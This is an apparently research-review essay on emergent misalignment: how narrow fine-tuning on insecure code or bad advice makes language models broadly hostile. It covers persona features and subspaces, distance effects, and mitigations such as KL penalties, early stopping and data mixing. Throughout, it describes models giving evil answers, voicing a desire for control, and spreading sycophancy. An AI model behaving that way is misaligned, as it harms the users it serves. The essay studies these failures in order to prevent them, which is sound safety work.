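Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using some of the model's pretraining data. They then gave 44 questions to the instruction-tuned GPT-4o and to copies fine-tuned on incorrect advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning. They steered with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

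The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat transcripts, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in its activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the study. Its activity had already risen in models trained on only 5% bad data, although those models still scored zero for misalignment.

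Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment, so that effect is unsurprising and less informative than what the features represent. Several represent characters or tones of voice. Most of the ten concern sarcasm or fiction, although the search could have found a feature for factual errors or broken code.

Feature activity also varied with the style of the training data. Some of the incorrect advice was cartoonishly wrong, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Models trained on it had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a feature for understatement. The inference account explains this difference well, since someone who tells people never to see a doctor may well be joking, while someone who gets a dosage slightly wrong probably isn't. However, the comparison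 used only one training run per dataset.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four instruction-tuned open models. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features they selected for steering could cause misalignment, while randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did. They also ran a million web documents through the models to see which activated these features. The top documents often described villains, domination or abuse, though some features responded to irony on almost any subject. These documents came from a public collection, so the search can't show which texts created the features.

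Fine-tuning also weakened features connected with being an assistant. In Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on bad medical data, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. A model that becomes hostile may therefore be losing its assistant character as well as gaining a new one, and a pretrained-only model has much less of that assistant character to begin with.

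### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues identified their features by comparing models before and after harmful training. Nadaf instead looked for a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. He had the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for code, medicine, finance and sport, and reduced each domain's differences to four directions.

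The four persona subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.0008. Some of this overlap comes from the method, because every subject used the same contrast between reckless and cautious. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf built in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801. But the shared part of the persona subspaces overlapped by only 0.182 with the shared part of the style subspaces, so the persona subspace doesn't just represent writing style.

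Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised misalignment from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4% as the strength increased, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

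These results are strong evidence that the subspace can control broad misalignment, but when it was removed, the model also stopped showing the behaviour it was being trained on. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that can't learn to give reckless advice about one subject has nothing to carry over to others, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the subspace separates a narrow bad habit from a broad bad character. Nadaf notes that the task score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes all the answers good will automatically lower it. He also can't rule out that the model lost the ability to represent bad characters altogether.

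The timing of the removal matters too. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared, so the trained disposition may also affect the output in other ways. When he removed the subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment stayed at 26.6%, apparently because training can produce the same activations by changing other weights.

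To test whether variety strengthens the effect, Nadaf spread about 230,000 tokens of bad data over four subjects. For comparison, he trained a separate adapter on each subject's share and added the four together without further training. Training on the mixture made misaligned answers more probable than adding the adapters did, as the inference account predicts. But a harmless mixture of four subjects had about 90% as much effect as the bad one on this measure. If the measure also includes the probability of aligned answers, the extra effect of training on the mixture becomes negative. The ratings of written answers were inconclusive, so this is weak evidence for the inference account.

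Nadaf favours inference overall but accepts that accumulation explains much of the shift under any fine-tuning, even when it is harmless. The two processes can occur together. Ordinary training may push a model slightly towards all sorts of answers, while evidence about a bad author adds a smaller push in one direction.

### Misalignment fades with distance

If fine-tuning simply replaced a helpful character with an evil one, the new character should appear about equally often wherever a harmful answer was possible. Li and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it doesn't. They took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, keeping only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Using activations from the instruction-tuned model before harmful training, they measured how far each prompt *x* lay from the average of the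 training prompts *x<sub>i</sub>*:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)$$

After the models were fine-tuned on insecure code or harmful advice, a judge model scored how evil their answers were. Prompts closer to the training data drew answers with higher evil scores. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evil score was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before the harmful training.

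This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues grouped prompts into bins of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each bin, which removes much of the variation. They also report the layer that gave the best correlation. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset didn't have that problem, and the pattern appeared across many layers, so these problems are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

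Askin and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied the kind of request and its subject separately. Misalignment spread more evenly across subjects than across kinds of request. For example, a model trained to be a bad tutor was much worse when tutoring in other subjects than a model trained to write bad critiques was. A contract summariser with a bad disposition might therefore show it more readily when summarising a novel than when giving legal advice.

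The format of the training data also has a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, and rewrote insecure code as advice about programming. In one example, a request for the model's favourite music became a request for a function that returned it. The code versions had roughly the same content but produced much less misalignment in answers to the standard questions. Changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

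Distance and format help explain where misalignment appears, but not why the model becomes misaligned rather than changing in some other way. The secure-code and insecure-code datasets use the same requests, so any test prompt is equally far from both on Li and colleagues' measure. Yet only training on the insecure programs made GPT-4o hostile. The training responses must therefore determine what kind of change occurs, even if the prompts determine how widely it spreads.

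The result refutes a uniform switch of character but is consistent with an inferred author whose influence depends on context, because the new prompt is also evidence about the author. A prompt that resembles the training data could make the bad author more probable, and a distant one could leave the usual assistant in place. Accumulation also predicts that the effect fades with distance from the training data if similar prompts have similar gradients, so we can't tell which account is right from distance alone.

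The effects of small prompt changes are harder to reconcile with a stable character. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the standard questions, which left their meaning mostly intact. The average evil score still varied by 50 to 75 points between versions of the same question, depending on the model. Distance couldn't predict these changes, but a direction fitted to the models' earlier scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

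### The comparison with an evil prompt

Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation by comparing the fine-tuned models with the original models, which they gave either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. For each method, the table shows the correlation between evil and distance from the insecure-code data. A strongly negative number means that evil faded as distance increased.

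| Instruction-tuned model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

On average, the prompted models lacked the pattern, but results varied greatly between models. Olmo showed the pattern about as strongly with the evil prompt as after fine-tuning.

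The comparison is also weaker evidence against the persona explanation than it appears. The prompted models had never trained on the insecure code, so there was no reason to expect their evil to fade with distance from it. A system prompt also tells the model to be evil in every conversation, whereas a fine-tuned model has to infer from context when the new behaviour applies. For the models given eight examples, a fairer test would measure distance from those examples. If evil faded with that distance too, the fine-tuned and prompted models would be more alike than they appear in this table.

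### One misaligned direction or several?

Li and colleagues found that whether harmful datasets move a model in the same direction depends on the format of the data. If every harmful dataset led the model to adopt the same villainous character, the directions should all be about the same. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were practically unrelated. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, even the directions for the medical advice and a version of it rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46, though the content was nearly the same.

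The differences also affected behaviour. Removing the medical Olmo model's own misalignment direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, grouped the datasets differently in Qwen2.5-32B. They corrected for directions in which activations vary greatly whatever the text, because these can make unrelated vectors look alike. Afterwards, code and medicine had the most similar directions, with a similarity of 0.27, while the similarity between financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The method therefore partly determines which datasets seem to share a persona. Drake and Eberstadt describe the result as a partly shared subspace in which each dataset uses a largely separate direction.

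Nadaf's four overlapping subspaces are compatible with this. He measured how one model represented reckless and cautious speakers before training, while Li and colleagues measured the directions that differently trained models ended up with. A model can have a common representation of recklessness and still learn different kinds of recklessness from bad code and bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their models had different patterns of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. The code models more often mentioned a desire for control, and the advice models more often gave harmful advice.

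The simulator view allows for different bad authors, such as a saboteur who hides flaws in programs and a quack who sells useless cures. But if format alone can change the direction so much, some of what researchers call a persona may be a habit tied to the layout of the text, like the maths-trained model's closing hash marks.

### Persona-model collapse

Narrow fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which Costa and Vicente (2026) call persona-model collapse in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They asked four instruction-tuned models to play 100 characters and rate 30 moral statements or considerations from 0 to 5. The models rated each item ten times per character, with very little sampling randomness.

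After insecure-code training, the models chose the ends of the scale more often. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define robustness as one divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings of the same question. Robustness fell by 75% on average after insecure-code training, which means the ratings became roughly four times as variable. But it also fell by 60% after secure-code training, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

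GPT-4o gives the clearest evidence that this isn't just a loss of ability. Its answers to open questions stayed coherent after insecure-code training, and it made no errors on a simple lookup task with the same response format. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

The internal evidence comes from Qwen3-235B. Costa and Vicente recorded its activations for 1,000 character descriptions and estimated how many directions carried the differences between them. If λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance along the *i*th direction, their measure is

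$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This measure equals *n* if the variance is spread evenly over *n* directions, and it doesn't change if every character moves the same distance towards evil. At the final layer, it fell by 10.5% after insecure-code training, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a percentage point. Secure-code training also cut Qwen3's average coherence on open questions from 98.8 to 45.6, so that version of the model is a poor example of harmless fine-tuning.

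The questionnaire results don't quite fit the word "collapse" either. The characters' average ratings moved further apart after insecure-code training. If the model could no longer tell characters apart, their ratings should have become more similar. Costa and Vicente attribute the wider gaps to cruder, all-or-nothing versions of the characters. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both wider and narrower gaps could count as a loss of subtlety.

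Collapse also can't easily explain why the answers are hostile. A model that mixed up its characters might give erratic advice, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour hitmen and enslavement. But selecting a toxic character doesn't fully explain the questionnaire results. Without role-play, most of the insecure-code models gave high ratings to care and fairness, which the original models rated low when playing a toxic character. Costa and Vicente accept that both changes may happen at once, with the model giving more weight to bad characters and playing all its characters less well.

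### How far this applies to pretrained-only models

Wang, Nadaf, Li, Costa and their colleagues measured the effects of harmful training in models that were already assistants. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, which suggests that the toxic persona comes from pretraining, but they didn't test a version of GPT-4o that had only been pretrained. Nadaf's subspace partly overlaps the direction for being an assistant, so assistant training may have helped to form it, but removing only the part of the subspace outside that direction still prevented misalignment.

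Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version on the same data in the same plain-text layout. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the pretrained-only model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the instruction-tuned model. After fine-tuning on good medical advice, the rates were 0.9% and 1.0%. The pretrained-only model could answer in prose, which avoids the main difficulty with the *Nature* experiment, where every answer was code.

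Insecure code had a much smaller effect, which depended on the training method. With a low-rank adapter, 1.8% of the pretrained-only model's answers were misaligned, against 3.4% of the instruction-tuned model's. With full fine-tuning, almost none of either model's answers were misaligned. The adapter moved both models' activations towards the misalignment direction, with cosines of 0.15 for the pretrained-only model and 0.11 for the instruction-tuned one. Full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

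These measurements also bear on the theory that insecure code merely undoes assistant training. Every fine-tuned version of the instruction-tuned model moved back towards the pretrained-only model by about the same proportion, whether its training code was secure or insecure. Only those trained on insecure code also moved clearly towards misalignment. Undoing assistant training therefore isn't enough to produce the hostile answers, at least in this model.

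Drake and Eberstadt detected the misalignment direction in the pretrained-only model before fine-tuning, but steering with it mostly made the text incoherent. When they transferred the direction to the instruction-tuned model, 2.8% of answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They conclude that a pretrained-only model can represent the persona without being able to express it reliably.

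That conclusion may depend on the prompts used. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the pretrained-only OLMo-3-7B towards evil, using prompts about what a character called Alex would do. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering raised the average evil score by about 11 points from a baseline of 1.5, and by about 19 to 25 points when the prompt was a dialogue. A pretrained-only model may be more likely to continue a story about a cruel person than to answer a question cruelly as itself, because it has no settled character of its own. The same steering directions had less effect on the evil score in the model's instruction-tuned descendants after those had trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

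The representations needed for author selection therefore seem to exist before assistant training, and in one family of models, bad advice affects pretrained-only and instruction-tuned models about equally. It is much less clear whether the distance pattern also holds in both. In an instruction-tuned model, misalignment may fade with distance because the model returns to its usual assistant character on unfamiliar prompts. A pretrained-only model has no such character to return to, so after narrow fine-tuning it might go back to imitating whoever seems to have written the prompt, or it might keep the only character it has been trained to play.

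## How often the change spreads, and training that keeps it narrow

In most of the experiments so far, researchers were trying to explain a change in off-task behaviour that they had already seen. To judge the risk, a developer also needs to know how often such a change happens and whether different training would prevent it.

### How common the effect is

In May 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein reported on twelve open models fine-tuned on insecure code. They counted a model as consistently affected only if it became significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart in two separate training runs. Only two models did, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B. Three more changed in one run. Larger models tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the drop in alignment score. However, that correlation is based on 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose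 size is an outside estimate. Most of the correlation comes from the few models above 200 billion weights.

All three models that changed in just one run had apparently only been pretrained. Among models with fewer than 200 billion weights, the effect appeared in two of the five runs on pretrained-only models and none of the 12 runs on instruction-tuned models. That is too few runs to establish a difference, but the results are a reason not to assume that a small pretrained-only model is safe.

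Domingues and colleagues published a broader comparison in November 2026, covering eight instruction-tuned models and 13 datasets. For each type of misbehaviour, they measured how much of the remaining room for getting worse the fine-tuned model had used:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

Here *r* is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* is the rate afterwards. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral's score may be inflated, because the model also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability. The training may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B, because its architecture is unusual and the low-rank adapter reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

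The two studies' findings on size may be compatible, because the largest model in the second has 70 billion weights, far below the range where Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects. The choice of data seems to matter more. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct didn't become more misaligned in either of Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, yet it had the second-highest score in the other study, where most of the datasets weren't code. In that study, the misalignment rate from insecure code averaged about 0% across the eight models on the standard eight questions. But when Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on subtly harmful advice in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, every one became misaligned.

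The effect became famous through fine-tuning on insecure code, but in open models that is one of the weaker ways to produce it. None of these studies measured how often fine-tuning on a harmless task changes a model's character, so they can't show how likely that is for a model fine-tuned to summarise contracts.

### A penalty that produces a narrow solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its data by giving bad medical advice and changing nothing else. Soligo and colleagues wanted to know why this doesn't happen. They first tried adding good advice on other subjects to the training data, which didn't work. They then added a penalty to the loss for any change in the model's behaviour on other subjects:

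$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x'_j),\; p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x'_j)\big)$$

*L(θ)* is the ordinary loss on the task, θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, and the *x′* are *m* pieces of off-task text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, is zero when the two models give the next token the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

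An instruction-tuned model trained with a strong enough penalty gave bad advice in up to 65% of its answers to medical questions and no misaligned answers to general questions. After ordinary training on the same kind of data, about 60% of medical answers gave bad advice and about 40% of general answers were misaligned. A model can therefore learn to give bad medical advice about as often without giving misaligned answers to general questions, though it then fits the training data less closely.

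This supports part of the services view. Drexler's argument required an objective that penalises off-task effects, and when the researchers used one, the model's bad behaviour stayed within its task. But when they removed the penalty and kept training it, the model became broadly misaligned.

### Why the broad solution wins without the penalty

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways. The first was efficiency, meaning how much a solution reduces the training loss for a given size of weight change. They measured size by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.

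Their second measure, stability, is how well a solution withstands random disturbance. They mixed noise into the trained weights:

$$w' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;w + \varepsilon\,n$$

Here *w* is the learned change, *n* is random noise perpendicular to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level they tried. Finally, they found that for the same size of change, the broad solution altered the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did.

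Surprisingly, a generally malicious model fits medical data better than a model that is malicious only about medicine. One possible reason is that the narrow model has to recognise a medical question before it misbehaves, and even an occasional miss adds a lot to the loss. As an invented example, suppose the broad model gives every bad token a probability of 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. The narrow model gives 0.62 when it recognises the subject, which it does 98% of the time, and 0.01 when it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.56, so it does worse overall despite being slightly better on almost every question. But real models are very good at recognising medical text, and a model could treat every doubtful case as medical while still behaving well on clearly unrelated questions, so missed cases may explain only a little of the gap.

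Efficiency is easy to connect with the simulator view. Suppose training minimised the total loss on the examples plus a cost for changing the weights:

$$k\,L(\theta) + c\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

This is equivalent to finding the most probable weights under Bayes' rule, with a prior that makes large changes improbable, so a solution that needs a smaller change has a higher prior. In the earlier worked example, the general saboteur beat the task-only saboteur because of an assumed difference in their priors. The efficiency measurements offer a reason for such a difference, at least for bad medical advice, so they could help explain author selection rather than provide an alternative to it.

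But the same reasoning works without any author. The four hash marks that spread from maths problems to advice about kickball may also have been easier to learn everywhere than only in maths. The broad solution's larger effect on pretraining text fits the idea that this solution uses something the model relied on heavily in pretraining, such as a type of character. Soligo and colleagues caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise, and that they ran no pretraining experiments.

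Changing only how the learning rate varies during training may not be enough to reach the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning rate schedules on one narrow dataset and found no convincing run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

The penalty requires a collection of off-task text and extra computation on each piece of it. It doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory if the fine-tuning uses a low-rank adapter, because software can switch the adapter off to get the original model's probabilities. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that computes the divergence on the task examples instead of off-task text. This greatly reduced misalignment, but it also penalizes the changes the developer wants. On algebra problems in which the arithmetic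 symbols had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% correct, while training with the penalty never got above 1%. On questions in Faroese, which the model could also barely answer beforehand, the penalty did no harm. A developer of a single-task service would probably do better to collect the off-task text.

Neither group tried the penalty on a pretrained-only model. There it would preserve the tendency to continue any text in the manner of its apparent author, rather than the existing assistant character it preserves in an instruction-tuned model. The contract summariser would then have no consistent disposition outside contracts, which is close to what the services view predicts. The summariser might also be harder to train, because learning to answer requests at all is a change that tends to spread, as Hewitt and colleagues' poem-trained models showed.

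### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein propose a simpler remedy, stopping training once the model has learned the task. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the latest copy that wasn't significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs where misalignment eventually appeared, this last safe copy had made an average of 93% of the model's eventual progress in writing insecure code, and more than 90% in five of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 was safe until step 8 of 40 in both runs, when it had already learned almost all of the task. The lowest figure was 75%, in one run of Qwen3-235B.

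Betley and colleagues had doubted in *Nature* that stopping early would be enough. The two papers used different models and tests, but the type of training data probably explains part of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, every model became more misaligned before making 90% of its eventual progress, now measured by training loss. On average, the last safe copy had made only 39% of that progress. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between medical advice and test questions about safety and harm.

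The study includes instruction-tuned counterparts for three of its pretrained-only models (assuming, as before, that the unlabelled Llama model is pretrained-only). The table shows how much progress each model had made on the medical data at its last safe copy.

| Model family | Pretrained-only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no safe copy | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.4% | 51.9% |
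| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 19.5% |

In two of the three families, there was little or no time to stop training the pretrained-only model safely. This fits Evans's report that pretrained-only models change earlier in training. But with insecure code, training of Schreiber and Goldstein's pretrained-only models could still be stopped safely at a late point.

Those late safe points may be partly an artefact. A copy counted as safe if the test found no significant difference, and for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base the judge seems to have scored too few completions for the test to detect a moderate one. The search also worked backwards from the end of training and stopped at the first copy without a significant difference, so a single noisy result could make a late copy look safe.

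Stopping early may also leave a tendency that shows only under certain prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models hostile system prompts. When told to be evil, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). But under three such prompts, Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, almost as often as the fully trained version (52% to 53%) and far more often than the secure-code version (21% to 27%). Stopping early seems to have prevented much of the change in DeepSeek-V3.1, but in Qwen3-235B it seems to have mostly kept the change from showing in ordinary use.

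The method needs no extra training data and uses somewhat less computing, but the developer has to save several copies of the model and run an off-task test on each. That isn't possible with a fine-tuning service that returns only the finished model, such as OpenAI's service for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate there to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank by 76.5%.

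### On-task and off-task rates follow one line

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that training settings can do much to separate a narrow change from a broad one. The researchers fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers on the trained subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They also varied the learning rate and, for one model, the length of training, the amount of data and several other settings.

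They compared the two rates after a probit transform, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 98% about 2 and 16% about −1. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a difference of a few points can represent a large change in behaviour. The transformed rates then fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{off}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{on}})$$

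Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, and *p*<sub>on</sub> and *p*<sub>off</sub> are the on-task and off-task rates. The slope β measures how quickly off-task behaviour changes with on-task behaviour. After the transform, a single line explained 97% of the variation across all the models and settings for medical training and questions about home repairs.

The line also helps predict results for a model not used to fit it, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. One exception is OLMo-3-7B-Instruct after training on extreme sports, which had a slope of only 0.16 for medical questions, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

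Most ordinary training settings move a model along the line without changing its slope. Varying the size of the low-rank adapter or the weight decay (a mild pull on the weights towards zero) changed the slope by at most 0.13. A developer who trains more gently therefore gets less spread mainly because the model has learned less of the task. This fits the finding that early stopping failed on medical advice. Early stopping seemed to work on insecure code, which may be a real exception, since Mukherjee and colleagues didn't train on code. Or the measure of coding progress may have levelled off while the model was still becoming more certain to write flawed code.

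### Training only the late layers

Mukherjee and colleagues found that one setting, the choice of which layers to train, changes the slope. When they trained only the last three layers on medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Training the last three layers also gave the flatter slope across all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice.

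A flatter line can mean more spread when the on-task rate is low. Suppose both lines have α = −0.5. At an on-task rate of 90%, the off-task rate is 62% with the steeper line and 49% with the flatter one. At an on-task rate of 10%, it is about 10% with the steeper line and 17% with the flatter one. The researchers therefore also compared runs with nearly equal on-task rates. Across all these comparisons, training the late layers reduced the off-task rate by a median of only 2 percentage points. Where both models gave unsafe answers to at least half of the on-task questions, the median reduction was 28 points.

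Training only the late layers takes little compute because it changes a small part of the network, but it may weaken useful learning too. In a separate test, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Training only the late layers also reduced how much the model's accuracy on other kinds of text rose as its accuracy on those passages improved. A contract summariser trained this way might do less well on contracts unlike those in its data.

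The method also failed to stop sycophancy from spreading. Models trained to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about as much on money and sport, whichever layers the researchers trained. Sycophancy may be the more relevant trait for a summariser, since a tendency to please can affect its summaries.

The "off-task" questions in this work are also fairly close to the task. Someone who asks how to repair a roof wants advice, just as someone with a medical question does, so an unsafe answer may show a habit of giving reckless advice rather than a hostile character. When the researchers rescored medical and home-repair answers with the usual instructions for judging emergent misalignment, 4.3% counted as misaligned, whereas 25.4% had counted as unsafe. The late layers still gave the flatter line under this stricter scoring.

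Nobody can yet say why the depth of the training matters. Adding a direction for unsafe advice to the activations works best in the middle layers and doesn't reproduce the pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues also didn't try a pretrained-only model, which has to learn to answer requests as well as do the task. It isn't clear that training the last three layers would be enough for both.

### Mixing in ordinary data

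Adding good examples from outside the task should make a generally bad author less probable. In the earlier worked example, ten helpful off-task answers cancelled a thousandfold advantage. Real models seem to need many more. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, bad medical advice still caused broad misalignment when it made up only a sixth of the data and the rest was good advice on other subjects. With a smaller share of bad advice, the model learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the broad one well.

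Kaczér and colleagues got much better results by adding just 5% ordinary requests and responses. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on bad medical advice, with one run for each method. The first two columns of figures give the percentages of misaligned answers to general and medical questions, respectively, and the last gives the percentage of incoherent answers to general questions.

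| Method | General | Medical | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8 | 51.7 | 11.2 |
| Penalty on the task examples | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.5 |
| Steering towards evil in training | 0.2 | 29.7 | 1.9 |
| 5% ordinary data, random | 4.4 | 52.0 | 13.3 |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.5 | 52.4 | 10.6 |

The steering method adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights change less to produce it, and stops adding it afterwards. This nearly eliminated broad misalignment but also weakened the trained behaviour, though less than when Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training. Only the mixed data left the behaviour on medical questions intact.

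To select the data, Kaczér and colleagues used several models that they had deliberately made misaligned with other datasets. They gave each candidate example *d* a score:

$$s(d) = \frac{\bar L_{\text{bad}}(d) - L_{\text{good}}(d)}{L_{\text{good}}(d) + \epsilon}$$

*L̄*<sub>bad</sub> is the average loss of the misaligned models on the example, *L*<sub>good</sub> is the loss of the original model, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score means a misaligned model is unusually bad at predicting the response. On the simulator view, such an example is strong evidence against a malicious author, so it makes sense that selected examples worked better than random ones here. The researchers also removed refusals, which scored highly but made the model's general answers less coherent.

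This success is hard to reconcile with Soligo and colleagues' failure. The two groups used different models, different bad advice and different good data. They may also have had different standards, since a rate of 4.4% is a large improvement but not a narrow solution. Both sets of results come from instruction-tuned models. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data can leave conditional misalignment behind, which is another reason for caution.

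The extra burden on a developer is small. Training takes about 5% longer, and selecting the examples requires running each scoring model once over the candidates. But if the starting model has only been pretrained, the mixed-in examples would probably also turn the contract summariser into a general assistant with a pleasant character, because they are general requests with helpful responses, much like the data developers use to create assistants. That may well be safer than the alternative, but it isn't a narrow system.

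### Retraining on harmless examples

A developer who discovers the problem only after training could fine-tune the model again on good examples, which takes little work if a few examples are enough. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in response length between the aligned and misaligned datasets largely explained why a small number of aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again.

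The need to match lengths shows how easily a superficial property of the data can be mistaken for a change of character. The repeated cycles matter to anyone who regularly updates a service, because a model that behaves well after one round of retraining may not do so after the next batch of task data. It isn't clear how a pretrained-only model would respond. It has no earlier assistant character to recover, so the harmless examples would have to teach it one.
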